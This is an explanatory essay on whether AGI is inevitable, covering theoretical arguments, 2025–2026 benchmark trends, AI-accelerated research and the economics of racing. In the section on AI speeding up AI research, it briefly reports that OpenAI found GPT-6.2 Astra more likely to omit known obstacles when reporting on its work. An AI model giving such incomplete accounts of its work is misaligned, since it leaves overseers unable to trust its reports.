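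The appendix to the original paper restores the contradiction by requiring Ingenia's method to learn from any source of data that a fast program could generate. With this requirement the proof works, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern a fast program could produce, a limitation that Guerzhoy traces to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work. It does not show whether human behaviour is one of the patterns that a fast method can learn.

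Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof does not depend on the data being about people, so it would also imply that no one can train a network to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use for testing. A network learned to do that well in 2012. The proof would even rule out training a network on the trivial task of deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

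He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of conditions. The problem is hard in general, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition involves only two variables. So the fact that the problem is hard in general doesn't show that a particular list is hard.

Human behaviour is highly structured. Records of chess moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see has the regularities of natural scenes. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, a result that also covers patternless or perverse problems reveals little about such structured problems. Guerzhoy adds that every practical learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet had a bias that suits images. No theorem rules out a bias that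 suits human thought, though nobody knows whether engineers will find one.

A defender could try to repair the proof by finding something unlearnable in human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues note that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation, so the record of what people do might contain patterns as hard to learn as any. Guerzhoy doubts that this would help. A spy might encrypt messages with a secret list of random digits that she uses only once. No learner could predict her coded messages without the list, but neither could her colleagues, so a machine that failed at this would not fall short of human intelligence. If the data included the list and her working, the task would become easy.

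Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Guerzhoy reports that they give some weight to the proof's restriction to sources that a fast program could generate, which should include human behaviour if thinking is a fast computation. He answers that this restriction still allows endless sources of gibberish that no person would produce. He doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

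Children are another reason to think the theorem is not about human behaviour. A child who watches and listens to the people around her gets far worse data than Ingenia has, yet within a few years she behaves like a person much more often than chance. The theorem covers every fast method of learning, and van Rooij and colleagues say it holds even if everything the human brain computes is tractable, so if it applied to human behaviour, it would also apply to the child.

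A natural reply is that the child inherits a brain that already suits human patterns. This moves the difficulty to evolution, which had to find that brain. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), three of whom later worked on the theorem, examined a similar move in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. They studied three theories in which people can think fast enough because evolution gave them a suitable mental architecture, and found that each theory only moved the intractability from the mind to evolution. Their paper was about theories of cognition and appeared four years before the theorem, so it is not a defence of it. If anything, their finding makes the problem worse, because evolution did produce the architecture.

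A better reply is that Ingenia has to match an existing pattern of behaviour, whereas evolution could produce any creature that survived, and "human-like" now means whatever it happened to produce. That would explain how evolution avoided the problem. But engineers can avoid it in the same way, since AGI has to perform as well as people and does not have to act like them. A chess program can win without making the moves a human player would make.

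Guerzhoy later used evolution to argue more generally against claims of intractability. If producing creatures with human-level language is intractable unless P = NP, and a physical process on Earth produced them anyway, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. The second could be true without our noticing, because of the observation selection effect. Guerzhoy thinks it would be more sensible to doubt that P ≠ NP.

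This leaves out a third possibility, that the one case evolution solved had a helpful structure and so needed no extraordinary luck. Solving one case is compatible with P ≠ NP, because a problem is intractable when the work needed grows too fast across an endless family of cases. Guerzhoy's own criticism of the Ingenia Theorem points to the same answer.

### New uses for old things

A third argument comes from biology. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the computer scientist Andrea Roli, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and the complexity theorist Stuart Kauffman argued that general intelligence depends on noticing new "affordances", the opportunities or obstacles that things present to a creature with goals. A screwdriver turns screws, but it can also open a tin of paint or wedge a door. An engine block can serve as a paperweight or crack a coconut.

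Roli and colleagues argue that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver in advance. The number of uses is indefinite, because it depends on what else is around and what somebody wants. The uses have no natural order, so a program can't work through them one by one. Nor can anyone deduce one use from another, since knowing that a screwdriver turns screws doesn't tell you that it can open a can of paint. They conclude that no algorithm can generate the uses, and that a program is confined to the possibilities its designers built into it. In their view, organisms aren't confined this way, so algorithms can't achieve AGI.

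Nobody can list every use of an engine block, but a person trying to open a coconut needs only one that works. A program could find that use if it represented the block by its weight, hardness and shape instead of by a list of approved functions. Roli and colleagues can reply that the list of properties is then fixed too, and that some uses will depend on a property nobody thought to include.

The claim about listing is also weaker than it looks. A simple program can print every possible string of letters in order of length, and it will eventually print a description of every use that anyone could describe. The difficulty is recognising the few good ideas. That search may be enormously hard, but it is not logically impossible, and engineers have many ways to make searches easier.

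Automated searches have found uses that nobody listed. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which a genetic algorithm rearranged the connections between transistors on a circuit board in search of a circuit that oscillated. One of the resulting circuits picked up a suitable signal from nearby computers, so the search had turned part of the board into a radio receiver. The researchers hadn't asked for a radio, and no list of functions in the program included one. Roli and colleagues could reply that the discovery depended on real circuits in a real laboratory, and that the algorithm only scored the results. That seems fair, but it would show only that an AGI needs contact with the physical world, which a computer can have through a robot or a laboratory.

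Language models can also suggest uses for objects. Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini (2023) gave chatbots and 256 people a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots scored higher on average, though the best human answers matched or beat theirs. This is only modest evidence, because the internet contains many lists of uses for everyday objects such as candles, and proposing a use in writing is different from discovering one by working with the object.

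Roli and colleagues answer the question about evolution and children by denying that either is an algorithm. Old parts repeatedly acquire new uses as species evolve. Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder of fish, which he thinks evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Roli and colleagues think no one could have deduced this change from the laws of physics and a description of the first fish with lungs. Their argument applies only to machines that follow programs, so it does not rule out evolution.

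This answer conflicts with the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. If a finite organism does something that no algorithm can do, no computer can simulate the organism, and the principle is false. The principle is a conjecture, so Roli and colleagues can deny it, but they need evidence of a physical process in organisms that a computer couldn't simulate. The difficulty of listing uses isn't evidence of one. People could fail to predict the swim bladder just because the calculation was too long and nobody knew the starting conditions. Roli and colleagues also limit their conclusion to AI that runs on algorithms, so it doesn't rule out building a general intelligence from living or lifelike materials.

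### Gödel and the Chinese room

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that human thought is not computation, and the physicist Roger Penrose later argued the same at much greater length. Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable. Lucas reasoned that a machine is such a system and that a person can see that its unprovable statement is true, so the person can do something the machine can't. But a person can be sure of the statement only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and she has no way of knowing that for rules as complicated as those a brain might follow. A machine can also prove that *if* its rules are consistent, the statement is true. And AGI only has to match human mathematicians, who make mistakes. Penrose can at least explain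 how evolution produced minds that do what machines can't, because he suspects that brains exploit a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce, though nobody has found such a process. Guerzhoy reads him as allowing that thought may be a more powerful kind of computation.

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in written questions, and by following the rules the man passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Many philosophers reply that the man is only one part of the system and that the system as a whole understands. This dispute doesn't affect whether anyone will build AGI, because AGI is defined by how well a system performs, and Searle stipulates that the answers are as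 good as a person's. If the room did equally well in every other cognitive domain, it would be AGI whether or not anything in it understood Chinese. Searle also regarded the brain as a biological machine, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could understand too.

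## What the record of recent systems shows

No general argument settles whether today's methods lead to AGI, but people can measure how AI systems perform as developers extend those methods. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems went from almost nothing to nearly full marks on several tests designed to be hard for them, which is the main evidence for the trajectory claim. Over the same two years, auditors found serious faults in some popular tests, and AI systems did badly at long tasks that had no answer key.

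### Scores that rose quickly

On ARC-AGI-2, the second set of Chollet's puzzles about unfamiliar rules, verified scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026.

The third set, ARC-AGI-3, is his collection of interactive games, released in March 2026. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a player has to explore the game, work out its rules, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. For each level, it set the human baseline at the median number of moves among the players who finished. The score depends on both finishing and the number of moves, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

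People can solve all the games. When the test came out, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September under the same conditions.

ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer moves than machines even after machines learned to finish the games. But in one run under easier conditions, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is a good but incomplete answer to the complaint that networks always need far more experience than people to learn something new. The comparison counts only moves inside the game and leaves out everything Astra had trained on beforehand.

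Progress in mathematics was just as fast. FrontierMath's Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched it in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98%. The two scores cover slightly different problems, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of the whole FrontierMath collection and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. A score of 98% on 43 problems means Astra missed one. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra then solved it and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

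OpenAI also tests its models on everyday jobs such as planning meals and filling in forms, using marking schemes that its users helped write. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 49.3%, and Astra scored 80% nine months later, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. This test deserves less weight than the other two because OpenAI is testing its own products.

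### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can finish. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has each model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

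METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) and its later updates give the following horizons:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 (release) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 (release) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 (release) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 (release) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

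The first four values are less exact than they look. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and the values for 2025 predate the correction. METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other groups later estimated a doubling time closer to four months.

Believers in the trajectory claim can extend this trend to an agent that could do a year's work unaided, which would be hard to describe as a mere tool. If the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it will reach a working month (about 167 hours) in the spring of 2027 and a working year (2,000 hours) in the summer of 2028.

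METR warns, however, that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length to distinguish a very good model from a better one. The forecast for 2028 therefore assumes that the trend continues for seven more doublings, through a range where METR can't yet measure it reliably.

### What the software around the model contributes

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which is the figure to compare with other models' scores. Changing the harness, the program that shows the model the game and carries out its moves, raised Astra's score to 99.9%.

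Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. Under the Provider Adapter harness, it can use memory features that its developer built. Astra's memory features preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations to fit in its input. The adapter raised Astra's score at every setting, including from 62.7% to 98.6% with maximum reasoning and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off.

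Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. A model that isn't reasoning has little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. TNW also corrects a comparison that it and many other outlets had published. They set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

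In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued that Sol's official score was low because the Standard harness threw away the model's earlier reasoning. Other researchers object that the adapter is proprietary and rivals can't use it, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. But the software project Strands Agents claims that Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the project's own open-source harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and much weaker evidence than a verified score. If it is right, good memory matters more than OpenAI's particular version of it.

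A person playing one of these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, so the adapter arguably makes the comparison with people fairer. It also required no fundamentally new idea, which is consistent with the trajectory claim. But changing the harness moved the score more than most new models do, so measuring how fast the models themselves are improving requires keeping the harness the same.

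ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, even at a score of 99.9%, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. This definition is stricter about learning than Shulman and Bostrom's.

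### When the test is wrong

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of how well AI models program. It contains 500 real problems from open-source software. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works. The name includes "Verified" because OpenAI paid developers to screen the problems in 2024.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the test and concluded that it was no longer useful. OpenAI examined the 138 problems that models failed most often and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole test, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A programmer who solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84%.

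OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This exposure raises scores, while faulty checks lower them, so adding or subtracting a few points can't correct a published score. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might mean that a model is better at programming or that it remembers more of the answers. OpenAI has since also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

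These faults don't explain the general rise in scores. ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for verified scores, and a model can't have memorised a game that its developers never saw. The audits are a better reason to distrust small differences between models and the last few points before a test reaches 100%.

### Half right is not reliable

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes.

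The model's odds of success are 1 to 1 on tasks that take a person 289 minutes and 4 to 1 on tasks that take 27 minutes. The shorter length is about 3.4 halvings of the longer one, so the odds improve by a factor of about 1.5 each time the task length halves. The same curve predicts 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven seconds. That figure should not be taken literally, since a few faulty tasks in the collection would be enough to produce it. But a model can evidently complete some very long tasks while failing many short ones.

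The gap may be a delay rather than a barrier. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, models would reach 80% reliability on a task about 14 months after first reaching 50%. Skilled people also fail some of METR's tasks, so perfection isn't the right standard for AGI.

Tests from late 2026 that demand consistency or finished work still find large gaps:

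- **Repeated success.** One test has a model answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, five times each. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, which got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts.
- **Operating a computer.** On OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took about 40 minutes over each task.
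- **Knowing what it doesn't know.** One index runs from −100 to +100 and penalises confident wrong answers. The best model scored 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).
- **Difficult professional work.** GDPx, a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 hard tasks in fields such as law, finance and engineering. In the results that Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon* reports, Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%.

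The 62.5% figure is less bad than it seems, because if the attempts were independent, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt was between 62.5% and 91%. It would be at the low end if the model always got some questions right and always got the others wrong, and at the high end if it were equally likely to get every question wrong. Users could learn to avoid questions the model always gets wrong, but errors that are equally likely on every question are harder to guard against.

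A low GDPx score is partly a result of policy. Developers have trained models to refuse some of the tasks in cybersecurity and biology, and a refusal can lower the score. When SemiAnalysis left out those two fields and a third, the alignment of AI behaviour, Astra moved from third place to first. But the test does suggest that a system can saturate research mathematics and still be a long way from doing most of what a professional does.

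### Why a rising score does not predict generality

AGI has to match people in virtually every domain, so it depends on a system's weakest ability, which an average score can hide. Suppose that general intelligence needs ten abilities and a test reports their average. If nine improve steadily from zero to the human level and the tenth stays at zero, the score will climb smoothly to 90%. Extending that trend would predict AGI shortly afterwards, even though the system still lacked the tenth ability.

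Real tests make this worse because they leave out some abilities altogether. Test designers need to score the answers, preferably by computer, so they choose tasks with clear answers. Developers then use tasks with checkable answers for reinforcement learning. The abilities that are easiest to test are also the easiest to train, so we should expect measured abilities to improve faster than the rest.

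Progress on ARC-AGI-2 did not carry over to ARC-AGI-3. By March 2026, systems could solve most of ARC-AGI-2, but the best score on ARC-AGI-3 that month was 0.5 per cent. The ARC-AGI-2 results therefore did not show that machines had nearly caught up with people at learning new rules.

People who believe AGI is inevitable can reply that the gap didn't last. Systems took about five years to beat the first ARC set, sixteen months to pass 90% on the second, and six months to reach 99.9% on the third, using the more generous harness. If each newly discovered weakness disappears faster than the last, the existence of weaknesses gives little support to the sceptics' case.

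This is a better argument than extending any single trend line, because it concerns weaknesses that developers hadn't trained for when the test appeared. But it covers only weaknesses that somebody managed to turn into a test. Nobody has a comparable series for judgement or for learning a job over several months, which are the abilities most doubters care about.

### Research without an answer key

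Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, devised a test of some of that judgement. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so no AI system could have read the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training examples.

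For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, and credits for renting chips. The human researchers then graded the agent's paper as they would a submission to the conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their results. Kirgis and colleagues had asked their collaborators for predictions, and nine out of eleven wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

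But the human researchers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with hypotheses much like the researchers' own and abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When automatic reviewers criticised a draft, the agents mostly added caveats instead of rethinking the work. One human reviewer complained that the other agent had tried a few unsuccessful signals and concluded that no useful ones existed.

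Few people could write a publishable paper in six days, and the original researchers had taken months. Still, both agents stopped with hours left and more than half of their model budget unspent, so they didn't fail for lack of time or money.

The experiment covered only two questions, and the graders, who had already answered those questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same failures, but both models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Blind review would also have problems. When NeurIPS had two committees separately review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

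The automatic reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and never recommended the papers in the agents' own review process. This is more encouraging for people who expect AGI, because if AI can recognise bad research before it can do good research, developers could use its judgments as a training signal. Kirgis and colleagues caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

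### Is AI speeding up the search for better AI?

Current methods may have gaps that would take people decades to close, but AI systems might shorten that time if they can do much of the research themselves.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company also reported no sustained twofold acceleration in progress.

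These two findings are consistent. Suppose Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. If the parts had to happen one after another, the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). For the pace of progress to double, AI would have to remove half the total time, including much of the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first of its publicly released models to reach that level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rating from OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined "High" as having about the same effect as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Such help would be valuable but would not replace researchers. OpenAI also found the new model more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known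 obstacles when reporting on its work, which is a drawback in a research assistant.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out how much help would be enough for AI progress to keep accelerating by itself. By this they mean that progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stayed fixed. The condition, in simplified form, is:

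return to research × research gain per point × points per gain in efficiency > 1

The **return to research** is the ratio of how fast algorithms improve to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio 1. The last term measures how much a model's capabilities rise as algorithms improve. They estimate a rise of about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, for every 2.7-fold gain in efficiency.

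Nobody has measured the middle term properly. It has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

To see how close the industry is, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold improvement over 16 points is about 9% a point (4 to the power of 1/16 is 1.09). That is too little for the loop, which would have required the engineers to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points.

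Even the 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which comes to between 2% and 4% a point. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so making people faster doesn't speed up every part of it.

The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one cited estimate suggests, and research effort still triples, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. The engineers' 9% would then be above the threshold, though METR's 2% to 4% would still be below it. So the calculation supports "probably not yet" but is too rough to support much more.

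The middle term is probably growing too. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview's were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

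Crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee AGI, because the acceleration might be short. If AI could reduce only half the cost of training a model, then even eliminating that half would make training only twice as efficient, and further progress would depend on reducing the other half. Some algorithms are also already close to their limits. Others help only on larger computers, so better ideas could be of little use until more chips were available.

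The acceleration could also be narrow. The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, and AI already does well on this kind of problem, which is well defined and quick to score. Systems could therefore improve rapidly at mathematics, programming and their own training but slowly at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. They add that a narrow system might happen to discover an algorithm that learns much more efficiently, and progress could then spread to other abilities.

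Forecasters doubted such an acceleration even before this calculation. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. The claim that AGI will eventually arrive doesn't depend on this acceleration, but many of the shortest timelines do.

### What experts expect

Surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict one another because they ask different questions. In a survey for a 2025 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. This is the best-known evidence that experts reject the trajectory claim.

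The panel published its results in March 2025, two months before the 3.0% score on ARC-AGI-2, so respondents hadn't seen most of the progress described above. The question is also ambiguous, because "scaling up" suggests making the same systems larger, while the current approach also includes reinforcement learning and agents with tools. A respondent who expected those additions to be enough could still have answered "unlikely".

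In their survey, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts instead asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median answer was 2047, and respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027. These estimates are not very precise. The previous survey, a year earlier, had put the median at 2060, and Sarma and colleagues add that the wording of a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

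These answers are compatible with the AAAI result, because people who think an idea is missing can still expect somebody to find it. The Forecasting Research Institute's median forecast of an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 also supports the claim that AGI is likely, but not that it is inevitable.

Experts have no special record at such forecasts, and recently they have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks, but it is a reason to expect AGI sooner only to the extent that the benchmarks measure what current systems still lack.

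### Results that would settle more

Both sides can explain most of the results so far. Better evidence would come from experiments where they expect different outcomes:

| Result | Reading for the trajectory claim | Reading against it | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, or 99.9% with the adapter | Systems can now learn unfamiliar games as economically as people | The games have fixed rules and goals, and better memory software did much of the work | First scores on a new test with open-ended goals, before developers can train for it |
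| METR's 50% horizon rose from 60 minutes to at least 16 hours in about a year | The trend will soon reach projects that take months | The tasks are mostly self-contained software jobs, and reliability is much lower | Month-long tasks from many occupations, with 80% horizons as well as 50% |
| The best model scored 12% on GDPx | New tests always start low, and refusals cost some models marks | Difficult professional work needs abilities that other tests miss | Scores on new tasks over the next few years, with refusals counted separately |
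| Human researchers rejected both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment | The agents did all the engineering, and newer models will judge better | Engineering skill improved without bringing research judgement with it | The same test with newer models, more questions, and people given the same six days |
| AI adds about 9% to research productivity per capability point, against a threshold of 15% | The gain per point is growing and may soon cross the threshold | The 9% is generous, and any acceleration may be brief or narrow | Randomised trials of how much each new model speeds up whole research projects |

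## Whether a feasible AGI would in fact be built

Even if AGI is feasible, it will exist only if somebody builds it. People usually assume that somebody will, and Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) makes that assumption explicit in its "technological completion conjecture". The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them.

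He reasons that a neglected technology gets easier to develop even while nobody works on it, because other research improves instruments and general understanding until developing it takes very little effort. Funding decisions can therefore change the order in which capabilities arrive, but they can't permanently prevent any of them from arriving.

Bostrom described two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would produce it, as in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence world. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though they continue the rest of science. His condition covers research in general, so a world that banned AI research but continued other research would still meet it. A permanent ban would make the conjecture false, along with the eventuality claim if it is read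 the same way, but both could still be true if the ban lasted two centuries.

A civilisation could also know exactly how to build AGI and never build it. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, takes the conjecture to concern whether an advanced civilisation could achieve something if it needed or wanted to, so on this reading such a civilisation would still satisfy the conjecture. Sandberg adds that not everyone needs to share the desire, since an individual or a small group may be enough.

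### Rivals and repeated discoveries

Competition is the usual reason to expect that somebody will want AGI badly enough to build it. Vinge argued in 1993 that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He reasoned that each advance in automation brings so much economic or military advantage that a country that forbids it merely lets someone else get it first. Fisher and Severini note that this argument was new in 1993 and that it concerns human society as well as technology.

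Vinge's argument is weakest in the case of deadly fear. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that a race between frightened rivals can be a "stag hunt", a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

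The country's best choice depends on how its leaders value the outcomes. Suppose they score extinction at 0, a world their rival leads at 60, a shared world at 80 and a world they lead at 100. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 50 (half of 100) and holding back is worth 72 (90% of 80), so they should hold back. If the rival races, holding back is worth 24 (40% of 60), and they should race too.

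Vinge's conclusion holds again if leaders score the outcomes differently. Leaders who think a world led by their rival is as bad as extinction, and who score a shared world at 50, get 45 from mutual restraint and 50 from racing. Leaders who think the extinction risk is imaginary get 80 from restraint and 100 from racing. Both kinds would race even against a rival who had stopped, and Carlsmith accepts that such people may be among the players. Mutual restraint also gets harder with more players. If ten developers would each hold back with 95% probability, independently, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%.

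The belief that AGI is inevitable makes the problem worse, because people who are sure a rival will build it have a reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini point out this pressure, and Carlsmith also warns that such prophecies can be self-fulfilling.

The other support for the conjecture is historical. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. The sociologist Robert Merton later found 261 examples of multiple discovery, as (Roughly) Daily reports, and noticed that people had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon itself. For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made them again. *Classics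 in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's conclusion that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that those made only once need a special explanation.

Ogburn and Thomas's list of things that were discovered twice is good evidence that AGI doesn't depend on any one genius or company. It is weaker evidence that somebody will build AGI at all, because it can't show how many possible discoveries nobody has made. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn their attention to the problem. People who think AGI needs a missing idea doubt that the knowledge has accumulated, and a ban would be meant to stop investigators from working on it. Ogburn and Thomas also thought that inventions could not be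 known in advance, so their list is an awkward basis for predicting a particular one.

### Technologies that people declined

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that the world "barely pursues any technologies", including some very valuable ones. Her best-known example is human reproductive cloning. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, most countries then banned the cloning of people, and thirty years later nobody has produced a confirmed human clone. Grace stresses that countries have held back from cloning and genetically modifying people even though they did not explicitly coordinate and either technology might have made them more competitive. When a scientist in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities imprisoned him.

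Cloning is a poor test of the competition argument, however, because hardly anyone wants it. Sandberg thinks the ban has succeeded simply because demand is so low. Technologies with large and obvious benefits make better tests. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where somebody could expect to gain a lot from a technology but declined it because of harms to others.

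AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* includes geoengineering among its larger cases. It estimates that spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Nobody has done it on a large scale, and opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. Studying it was once taboo too, but after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold.

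Other refusals have ended or were never worldwide. Grace writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely to please its dairy farmers. Italy banned nuclear power, but France kept building reactors. A country can keep reactors off its own territory by banning them, but one successful AGI project anywhere would be enough to make the eventuality claim true.

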